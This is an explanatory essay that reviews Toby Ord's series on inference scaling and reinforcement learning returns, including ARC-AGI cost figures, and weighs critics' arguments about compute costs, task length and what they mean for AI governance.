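# Toby Ord's 2025 essays on inference scaling and what they imply for AI governance

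## What the essays are about and the terms they use

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published a series of essays on how AI companies turn computing power into more capable models. The essays are about scaling, which means improving a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) by using more computation while keeping the basic method much the same. For several years, scaling mostly meant bigger training runs. From late 2024, companies also began to release models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and results on hard mathematics and programming tasks rose sharply. Ord asks how a shift from more training to longer thinking would affect AI governance, the laws, company policies and international arrangements intended to keep powerful AI safe.

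Ord thinks the shift to inference scaling changes a good deal for AI governance. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that lawmakers in Europe and the United States wrote rules for the most capable models by singling out those with the largest training runs. This works less well if much of a model's capability depends on how much computing power each user buys per question, rather than on training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees less of a break. In a remark that Ord quotes, Amodei says that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit".

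Researchers also dispute whether the shift is as large as Ord believes. AI systems use more computing power per task than they used to, but they also take on bigger tasks. A translator likewise spends longer on a novel than on a letter without working any harder per page. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord on this basis. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Ord uses it more broadly, for getting better results by using more computing power each time a model runs. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two sides also expect different things to happen to the price of AI work.

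### Where the computing power goes

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. A company uses compute in three places.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model using a vast body of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a short word or part of one). Pre-training was the main source of progress until about 2023. OpenAI increased its pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

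Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. The important technique for this debate is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it scores. These are often tasks with checkable results, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that has to pass tests.

The third place is use by customers. Inference means running a finished model to get an output, and it happens every time a customer asks a question.

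Developers also run models during training, which blurs the boundary between training and inference. RL consists largely of a model producing attempts, and a developer can have one model write material for training the next. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of many runs of an earlier model, o1. He therefore separates inference-at-deployment, which serves users, from inference-during-training, which helps build better models inside the company. He considers this the more important distinction for governance. Customers pay for inference-at-deployment and see its results, whereas a company could do a great deal of inference-during-training without anyone outside knowing.

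Reasoning models made these issues pressing. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. A reasoning model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. "Thinking longer" means little more than producing more tokens before answering. RL makes the extra tokens useful, since an ordinary model told to write thirty pages would mostly ramble. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares an AI developer to an employer who wants better work from the staff and can give them either more years of training or more time for each task.

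In the same comparison, the employer pays for the schooling once but for the extra hours on every job. AI costs work the same way. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company spends $100 million training a model, and each answer then costs one cent to produce. If customers ask a billion questions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each answer, for a total of eleven cents. At ten billion questions, training adds only one cent, and the total falls to two. Now suppose the model thinks twenty times as long, so that each answer costs twenty cents to produce. At ten billion questions the total is twenty-one cents, and more questions can never bring it below twenty. This is what Ord means when he writes, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that a company cannot make up these costs in volume. Running a model does get cheaper from year to year as chips and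 software improve, but at any given moment the longer answer still costs twenty times as much to produce as the shorter one.

The sum leaves something out, which is that a bigger training run usually produces a bigger model, and a bigger model costs more to run. Ord deals with this in an appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Leaving aside constant factors, Ord writes the compute that a model uses over its lifetime as

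C ≈ ND + P + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters, the numbers in the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens in the training text, P is the compute for post-training, d is the number of questions the model answers, and I is the number of tokens it produces per answer. N appears in the first and last terms because each token, in training or in use, passes through the whole model.

Ord suggests figures of a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer for a model roughly the size of GPT-4. On those figures, use overtakes pre-training once the model has answered ten billion questions. He says frontier commercial models "apparently" usually pass that point.

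The formula also allows a fairer comparison between the two ways of using more compute. The standard way to make a pre-training run ten times larger is to increase both the parameters and the data by about the square root of ten, a little over three. Each answer then takes about three times as much compute. Letting the old model think ten times as long leaves training compute unchanged but uses ten times as much for each answer. For a company that already uses most of its compute to serve customers, tenfold pre-training therefore roughly triples the total, while tenfold thinking multiplies it by nearly ten. The result reverses for someone with a single hard problem, because work on one question could run to trillions of tokens before it noticeably changed the model's lifetime total.

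### Time horizons and logarithmic charts

Much of the later argument concerns AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose two-hour horizon means it could complete half of the tasks that take human software engineers two hours.

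The time horizon measure comes from the research organisation METR. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs, and it doesn't include the cost of the attempt. Ord therefore uses an "hourly cost", which is the cost of running the agent on a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. His critics tend to prefer a cost ratio, which divides the AI's cost of completing a task by what a human would charge for it.

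Most of the charts in the debate use a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, as on a ruler. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI's chart for o1 is a good example. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads it as showing accuracy on a mathematics test climbing from roughly 20% to 80% while the compute per answer grows a hundredfold. The points lie close to a straight line, which puts a score of 50% at ten times the starting compute. Here is where those three scores would fall on two charts, each ten centimetres wide:

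| Compute per answer | Score | Distance along a logarithmic axis | Distance along an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 10 | 50% | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| 100 | 80% | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The two charts show the same data. On the logarithmic chart, the line climbs steadily from corner to corner, which suggests steady progress. On the ordinary chart, the line rises thirty percentage points in the first centimetre and takes the remaining nine centimetres to rise another thirty, which suggests that the method is nearing its limit.

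Readers of technology charts are more used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. On those charts a straight line means exponential growth, which looks slower than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that each further step of progress takes a fixed multiple of the compute the previous step took, so the progress looks better than it is. Statisticians call the two types log-linear and linear-log, but hardly anyone remembers which is which, so Ord proposed calling the second a "log-x chart". Such charts are legitimate, and often the only legible way to plot results when the compute varies by a factor of a hundred or more. Ord mainly objects that people get excited by the straight line without looking at the axis.

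### Ord and the order of the essays

Ord works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and was previously at the Future of Humanity Institute, both at the University of Oxford. He is best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations, according to his profile page at Forethought, a research organisation with which he is affiliated.

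Ord writes from outside the AI companies, which limits his evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its o1 chart before publishing it, and companies generally keep their training data and training curves confidential. Several of Ord's figures are therefore estimates that he read off published graphs or worked out by comparing publicly available models. He acknowledges this and says that people inside the companies could easily do some of the same analyses properly.

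The essays came out in the order below. The dates are Ord's, and Forethought's listing differs by a day for two essays.

- 13 January 2025: *The Scaling Paradox*, on how much extra compute each improvement in AI has required.
- 21 January 2025: *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, on how to read the charts that accompanied o1 and o3.
- 12 February 2025: *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, on what follows for policy if the compute moves from pre-training to inference.
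- 7 May 2025: *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, which proposes that agents have a constant hazard rate, the hazard rate being the chance of failing in the next moment of a task given no failure so far.
- 19 September 2025: *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, on how little information a model gets from RL for each hour of training.
- 3 October 2025: *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an attempt to separate the benefit of RL training from the benefit of longer chains of thought.
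- 20 October 2025: *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which compares the returns on RL with those on pre-training and inference.
- October 2025: *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revision of the February essay for the research organisation GovAI, with several of its conclusions softened.
- 22 December 2025: *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, on whether agents are getting dearer per hour of human work.
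- 4 February 2026: *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which Ord accepts new evidence against his proposal of the previous May.

That same week the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, posted the series together, and Ord answered readers' questions there. His replies, in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, qualify the essays, which can sound more final than he intends when read singly. He doesn't expect companies to give up any of the three uses of compute, and thinks they will do best to balance them, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 between pre-training, RL and inference. He accepts that a new kind of scaling may take over when the present ones run out, and he is neutral on whether the statistical laws of pre-training will continue to hold. He guesses that scaling will matter about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, because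 he thinks the gains from all three uses of compute have been steady only because the inputs have grown exponentially.

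## Ord's case that each step of progress costs exponentially more

Ord's essays add up to a single argument, which is easier to weigh in logical order than in the order he published it. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. The scaling laws, the statistical relationships that persuaded companies to build ever larger models, are reliable but describe poor returns. Each further halving of a model's error takes vastly more compute than the last.
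2. Companies could afford this for some years because they started from small training runs. Then the growth of pre-training stalled. In Ord's words, "the most important trend in modern AI came to an end".
3. Companies turned to reinforcement learning, which is an inefficient way to teach a model. Ord separates what a model learns from RL from the extra thinking time that RL makes usable, and he credits the thinking time with most of the early gain.
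4. That leaves inference. Its returns are poor too, and someone has to pay the cost again every time the model runs.
5. AI at its best therefore gets dearer to use, extra compute brings less progress than it did, and governance built around large training runs has to change.

Much of Ord's argument depends on its first claim, that returns to compute are poor. If they were good, companies could restart progress with modest spending, and a stall in pre-training would hardly matter.

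### A million times the compute for half the error

*The Scaling Paradox* begins with a paper that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They measured test loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and found that it fell smoothly as they added compute, data or parameters. The relationship was a power law, meaning that the loss varied with the amount of compute raised to a fixed power. For compute C and loss L,

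L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ord turns this round by defining accuracy, a, as one divided by the loss. Halving the loss then means doubling the accuracy, and the compute needed is

C = k × a^20

where k is a constant. Doubling a multiplies C by two to the twentieth power, which is 1,048,576. This is the source of Ord's claim that half the error costs a million times the compute. Smaller improvements work out as follows.

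| Compute, relative to the start | Loss, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 70 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The table includes a row for 70 because, by Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If the 2020 law held throughout, each of these celebrated advances cut the loss by only about a fifth. The powers in the laws for data and parameters are about 11 and 13, which are lower than the 20 for compute but still very high. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as some fixed power of what they want from it, and intractable if those resources grow exponentially. Ord doesn't find a twentieth power reassuring, because the powers they have in mind are rarely above three.

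OpenAI's published charts made the returns look better than this. Both axes were logarithmic, but the horizontal axes covered many orders of magnitude and the vertical ones about half of one. Because each chart was scaled so that its line ran from one corner to the other, the steepness of the line on the page conveyed no information.

On a similar chart, the curve from the Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al., 2022) bends, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law would predict. Ord takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But some of the bend may arise because the loss has a floor above zero. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so nobody can predict text perfectly. A curve that approaches a floor will bend on this kind of chart even if the avoidable part of the error keeps shrinking as a power law.

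### Why progress was fast anyway

Ord attributes AI's rapid improvement to extraordinary growth in inputs. He uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which together increased effective compute twelvefold annually. At that pace a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, so the error can still halve within a few years despite the scaling law's terrible returns. Ord calls this growth a remarkable feat of logistics by the companies, but he thinks most people should count it as a cost of AI progress, not a benefit.

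Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If the next step in quality took 70 times as much compute before an improvement, it still takes 70 times as much afterwards, but from a lower starting point. The outcome of his best-known forecast, discussed later, depended on how fast that starting point moved.

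Ord argues that the scaling laws still impressed people like Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, because there was a great deal of room to spend more. The experiments of 2020 were cheap enough that a large company could afford a run costing thousands of times more. The possible prize was also enormous, since a system that could do more than half of all human labour would repay almost any training bill. And if models became good enough to improve AI themselves, companies might only need to keep up this inefficient scaling until then. But the room to spend more is finite. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that companies had already used one millionfold increase to halve the error, that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that after that scaling would "probably" be finished.

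Revenue could in principle scale better with compute than loss does. *The Scaling Paradox* allows that a small technical gain might bring in a great deal of revenue, which would make it commercially sensible to keep spending more on compute. OpenAI later published a pair of graphs that seemed to show this, with its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. When a reader asked about them in the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord accepted the numbers but not the claim that more compute had caused the revenue. If it had, revenue would scale as compute to a power of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for accuracy, and that power would have had to stay at 1 while the company moved from pre-training to RL and inference. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. His explanation seems right, but it leaves open how much customers will pay for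 better models.

### Whether test loss is the right measure

Ord's claim that halving the error takes a million times as much compute gets much of its force from the choice of units. Test loss is a logarithm, and in the usual definition a loss of 6 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 400, while a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. The millionfold increase that "doubles accuracy" on Ord's measure therefore makes the correct token about twenty times as probable. That is still a poor return on a million times the compute, so the diminishing returns are real, but there is no fact of the matter about whether the model became twice as good or twenty times as good.

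People want models that can do things, and loss is only loosely linked to ability. Lourie (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) similarly criticizes the industry for applying the word "scaling" in turn to parameters, data, RL and thinking time, when clear laws exist only for the loss of a model of a given size trained on a given amount of the same kind of text.

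This weakens the first step of the argument but doesn't reverse it. We can't infer much from an exponent of 0.05 about how much more useful the next model will be, and Ord says that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures. Equally, optimists can't cite the smoothness of the scaling laws as evidence that usefulness will keep rising. The better evidence for Ord's pessimism about pre-training is that each improvement users noticed took about 70 times the compute.

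### Straight lines and brute force

With inference, the measure is usually a test score, and the returns have a different form. In symbols, the straight line on a log-x chart is

score = A + B × log(compute)

The cost therefore grows exponentially with the score, which is worse in principle than the twentieth power in the law for loss. In his essay on these charts, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that brute force, or trying repeatedly until something works, leads to exponential cost.

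Ord takes a real example from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. They gave models mathematics and programming problems, allowed up to thousands of attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Between about 20% and 80%, the score usually rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale.

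This could happen on a test where the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is one in ten for a third of the problems, one in a hundred for another third and one in a thousand for the rest. Ten attempts will solve most of the first group and few of the others. Solving most of the second group takes about a hundred attempts, and most of the third about a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds roughly the same number of solved problems, even though the model itself hasn't improved. The line can't stay straight forever because no score can pass 100%, so over a wide enough range it becomes an S-curve that is flat at both ends.

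OpenAI's chart for o1 also looked straight, so the chart alone could not show whether o1 did anything better than try repeatedly. Ord's "educated guess" was that it did, because otherwise it probably would not have taken so long to develop. Trying repeatedly also requires a way to recognise the right answer among a thousand wrong ones. Programmers can test code, but few other kinds of work are so easy to check.

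### What o3 cost per puzzle

This argument became famous through an example from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were long very hard for AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with far more. The best o1 result charted alongside these scores was 32%, and o1 had come out only three months earlier.

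Ord objected that the chart never compared the two models at the same cost. The high-compute version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 to run on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. He then estimated how long the price would take to come down. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year and hardware was getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so the price would fall roughly fourfold a year, or by a factor of 1,024 over five years. On this view, OpenAI had shown what the same money would buy in about 2030. Ord stressed how uncertain the figures were. His best guess was that an AI would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, which he shortened to five in a later version of the essay.

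For a few months, o3 appeared to cost much more than first estimated. Ord (2025) reported on X that April that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, had raised its estimate for the low-compute version from $20 a puzzle to $200, because OpenAI was charging far more than expected for a weaker model. He presumed that the high-compute figure had risen to about $30,000. For that price, he calculated, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. That came to some 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His ten-year-old could solve one in about four minutes. At the revised prices, o3 hardly improved on the o1 trend, although the smaller o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute, clearly did.

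OpenAI put a different model on sale that month. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium one. According to OpenAI, the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle collection, and the released model offered less thinking time than the preview had used. The December result came from a preview that no customer could buy, so Ord was right to warn against reading it as three months of ordinary progress.

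After that, the price fell much faster than Ord expected. The table below covers ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark. Most of the figures come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), which puts o3's high-compute cost at about $4,500. The last row is ARC Prize's result for a Google model released in February 2026, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

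| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 98% | $0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both beat o3's score for less than the $3 that Ord took as the human price. Vahdati and colleagues put the human cost at 30 to 60 cents, assuming a minute or two of work at median wages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost falls within that range. Ord's thousandfold fall in cost took about fourteen months. The estimate of "less than six years" was literally correct, but the reasoning behind it implied about five years, which was far too long.

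Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold drop in cost between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro largely to fewer attempts per puzzle, and doubt that the reasoning itself became so much more efficient. The version of o3 that made 1,024 attempts scored twelve percentage points higher than the six-attempt version but cost about 175 times as much. Measured from the six-attempt version instead, the cost still fell fiftyfold, from $26 to $0.52, while the score rose 22 points. Ord's rate would have given a fall of about fivefold over the same period.

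Familiarity with the benchmark may also have helped. The survey suggests that companies train their models on large numbers of artificial puzzles of the same type, in which case ARC-AGI would understate the cost of reasoning in general. That remains possible, but newer models have also done well on the foundation's harder versions. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. On ARC-AGI-1, the leading models had all reached 98.5%, and Alibaba's comparatively small Qwen3.8-27B had matched the 87.5% that o3 had needed a thousand attempts per puzzle to reach.

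### A higher slope or a higher plateau

Ord had said in advance that either of two changes to the curve would impress him. The curve might level off at a higher score, so that a method that could never pass 40% was replaced by one that reached 80%. Or it might become steeper, so that each further gain took a smaller multiple of the compute. He was less impressed by a shift of the whole curve to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor. He called that "not bad" but short of great progress for a method whose compute needs grow exponentially.

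His example of a steeper curve comes from game-playing programs. A simple chess program examines every sequence of moves up to a certain depth, and the work grows exponentially with the depth. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip branches that could not affect its choice. At best this halves the exponent, so the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. The work still grows exponentially, but the slope on a log-x chart doubles. Ord also liked a METR chart in which human researchers, given more hours on a machine-learning problem, improved along a visibly steeper line than the models did. He asked companies to publish charts of a new model's results over a range of budgets that overlapped with the old model's, and to include lines for brute force and for people.

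By June 2025 ARC Prize's public leaderboard provided part of this, and Ord added a note to his essay. Successive OpenAI models appeared to follow much the same S-curve, each further to the left than the last. He estimated that the cost of the same performance had fallen about fiftyfold since the first o1 results, but saw no clear evidence of a higher plateau or a steeper slope.

The later results are harder to explain as only a leftward shift of the curve. When the o3 preview went from six attempts to 1,024, its score rose about five points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, reaching 98% would have taken another hundredfold increase, to about $450,000 a puzzle, and more if its curve was already flattening. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% for 52 cents a puzzle. This suggests that Gemini also has a higher plateau, though nobody ran o3 far enough to show where its score would have levelled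 off.

Ord's account of the general shape of the returns has held up better. Across the systems with published costs, Vahdati and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a score about 15 percentage points higher, which is the logarithmic pattern he described. Anyone choosing how much to spend on a given day still faces that pattern. But Ord expected too little improvement in the constant factor. On this benchmark it improved several thousandfold in just over a year, so the slope hardly mattered for a buyer who could wait that long.

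The slope can also matter less if one very good answer is worth far more than many fairly good ones. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that logarithmic returns will hold back everyday use, but gives the hypothetical example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem on which a $100 query makes no progress. A test score weights every problem equally, so it would miss most of the value of such an answer.

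### What Ord clarified in February 2026

Ord's replies in the thread with Tremlett came just before Gemini 3.1 Pro and state his position more loosely than the essays do. He thinks that buying more chips to get more useful models is already "running out of steam" for pre-training and soon will be for RL and inference. This could happen even if the scaling laws for test loss continue to hold, since those laws don't measure usefulness. He compares the longer-term prospect to Moore's law, in which the steady trend may have been a series of S-curves, with each new technique taking over as the last one flattened. But he denies that anyone can count on the next technique arriving in time.

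Ord estimated that scaling will matter about half as much as before. A reader questioned this, having expected the effect to keep shrinking with each generation of models. Ord replied that "half" was a rough way of saying that scaling would go from a big deal to a substantially smaller one, not a formula, and that each use of compute has its own dynamics. He expected skilled AI researchers to matter more as a result, and companies to return to getting what they could from pre-training once they had found the best mix. In a separate reply to Redwood Research, he granted that agents on small budgets can show increasing returns.

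Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and a more appreciable one from 2027. He thought there were still gains to come because RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The ARC Prize results for 2026 show no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78% for the models it released in July and 99.95% for those it released in September. But Ord had anticipated that scores that weren't adjusted for cost might keep rising because companies were spending more on each attempt. He added that RL works best on tasks with checkable answers, so benchmarks are now a weaker guide to how good a model is at everything else.

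## The opposing case that AI uses more compute because it does bigger tasks

Ord's critics mostly accept that AI companies spend exponentially more to get steady gains. They deny that reasoning models were a break with what came before, or that the cost of running them will rise above the cost of paying people to do the same work.

### The view that nothing fundamental changed

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei treated the arrival of reasoning models as an ordinary event. In his account, results improve smoothly with more training, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. Companies put the savings into a smarter model because it is worth so much. Every so often they also add a new kind of training, as they did in 2024 with RL on chains of thought. Spending on RL was so low at first that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge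 gains, and Amodei said companies were rushing to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

A year later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis had become, given that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Amodei said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a memo arguing that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, such as raw compute and a large, broad supply of data. He said RL scales like pre-training, with results improving log-linearly as training goes on, in maths contests and many other kinds of task.

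Log-linear improvement appears as a straight line on Ord's charts, which have a logarithmic x-axis, so Ord and Amodei are describing the same shape of curve. Ord emphasizes that each step takes more compute than the last, while Amodei thinks a method that worked for pre-training is working again.

Amodei also has an answer to Ord's point that RL helps mainly with tasks whose answers a computer can check. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. That changed with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expects RL to generalize in the same way as companies extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks, though he is a little unsure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

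This is a reasonable history of training, but Ord's main worry is the cost of each use. Amodei discusses that cost in his 2025 essay mainly to point out that prices fall. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. Both models answered without a long chain of thought. A model that wrote thirty times as many tokens per answer would cost three times as much to use, even at a tenth of the price per token.

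### Two reasons for a bigger bill

Ryan Greenblatt dealt with the cost of use directly in the February 2026 post for Redwood Research. He pointed out that the compute per task can rise because the AI is doing larger tasks, or because it is using more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same task. We can write this as

AI cost = cost ratio × human hourly wage × task length in human hours

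If the wage stays the same, the AI's bill can grow only through the cost ratio or the length of the task.

Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour, the rate Ord read off METR's chart, and an AI does the same work for 3% of that, which is close to the measured ratios discussed later. A one-hour task costs $120 with the engineer and $3.60 with the AI. An eight-hour task costs $960 with the engineer and $28.80 with the AI. Both costs rise eightfold, so the AI still costs $3.60 for each hour the engineer would need. The last column below shows a different AI, whose cost ratio rises tenfold each time its tasks get eight times longer.

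| Task length | Engineer | AI at a constant 3% | AI with a rising cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | $3.60 (3%) |
| 8 hours | $960 | $28.80 | $288 (30%) |
| 64 hours | $7,680 | $230.40 | $23,040 (300%) |

Both AIs make the same progress in task length, and the cost per task grows exponentially for both. The AI that stays at 3% of the engineer's cost keeps its price advantage as tasks get longer, while the one with the rising ratio costs three times as much as the engineer after two steps. Greenblatt therefore counts only gains from a rising ratio as inference scaling, because a company can keep making those gains only until the AI costs about as much as a person.

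### The frontier of budget against task length

Greenblatt explains the idea with a frontier, a curve on logarithmic axes that shows the longest task the best available AI can complete with a 50% success rate on each budget. The human frontier is a straight line by definition, because the chart measures tasks in human working time, so twice the money buys a task twice as long. He expects the AI frontier to start roughly parallel to that line at a much lower cost, so that doubling a task's length roughly doubles the AI's cost. Beyond some length the curve flattens, and more money buys little extra length. A more capable model is somewhat cheaper on short tasks and stays on the straight part of the curve up to longer ones.

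His charts use invented numbers, which he calls "fake data". They illustrate what he expects and are no evidence about real models.

The same curves look different when the horizontal axis shows cost as a fraction of human cost. The straight part becomes vertical, since tasks of one hour, two hours and eight hours all cost 3% of what a human would cost. A better model extends this vertical part upward, so its users can get longer tasks done at the same 3%. In a real shift to inference scaling, the new model would do little better than the old one at 3% of human cost, and would have a clear advantage only for users willing to pay, say, 30% or 100%.

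Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was vertical. He allows exceptions, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the key advances let models make good use of far more compute relative to human cost. He also expects intermediate cases in fields where answers are easy to check, where eight times the compute might double the task length. The cost ratio would then quadruple with each doubling, rising from 3% to 12%, 48% and then 192%.

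Ord had made much the same distinction two months earlier. He wrote that if the length of agents' tasks and the cost of doing them both triple each year, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. But he thought METR's data suggested that costs were growing faster than task length, so the disagreement is about the measurements.

In a comment on the post, Ord said Greenblatt was "on to something" in separating a harmless kind of inference scaling from a problematic one, but he wasn't sure Greenblatt had found the right dividing line. In METR's data, the curves of successive OpenAI models cross, so the newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt replied under Redwood Research's post that these curves are not frontiers, meaning they don't show the best each agent could do on a given budget. METR ran each agent on a large budget and counted what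 it had finished at each level of spending. An agent that leaves a crucial step until late will therefore look useless on a small budget, even if it could have planned its work to fit one. Ord agreed, so neither of them had real data for the chart Greenblatt had drawn.

METR (2026) has since considered how to collect such data. It recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance, and warns that a single cost ratio holds for every level of performance only if the human and AI curves have the same shape. METR usually pictures the AI's curve flattening sooner, in which case a ratio of 3% on short tasks does not guarantee the same ratio on long ones. The straight part may also be shorter for ordinary jobs than for benchmark tasks, because an engineer on a real project spends much of the time finding out what the task is.

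Some later evidence fits Greenblatt's picture. METR quotes a 2026 study by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gain "mainly from greater task reach and reliability" and less from efficiency. The newer models complete tasks that earlier ones could hardly have done at any price. The study would be more conclusive if it compared the cost of those tasks with the cost of human work.

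### Whether the work is worth the money

A user can also save more money as the cost ratio rises. METR suggests measuring an agent's economic value by what a human would charge for the same result, minus what the agent costs. In the table above, the AI saves its user $116.40 on the one-hour task. If it does the eight-hour task at 30% of human cost, it saves $672, even though the user pays ten times as much per hour of human work replaced. The saving disappears only when the ratio reaches 100%, and even then some buyers may want the AI for its speed.

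OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument about its whole business. The graphs of its compute and revenue mentioned earlier come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026). Annualised revenue grew about tenfold in two years, to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Friar said that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) repeated the point in July, arguing that more capable models make the work they do more valuable.

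Ben West, commenting in Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, took Friar to mean that exponentially rising costs are fine if the value of the output also rises exponentially. He saw a difficulty in METR's figures, because if human wages are constant, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which can't justify more than doubling the cost. But he found this reasoning implausibly simple and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its abilities.

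Ord's main answer was that revenue probably drove compute, not the other way round. He also suggested that the company might be setting its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. He doubted that ten times the compute in any one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue, since revenue also depends on competition and on how many new customers are left to find. This is a good reply to Friar's figures, which cover three years at one company. It doesn't answer West's question, because neither of them had data on what customers gain from longer tasks.

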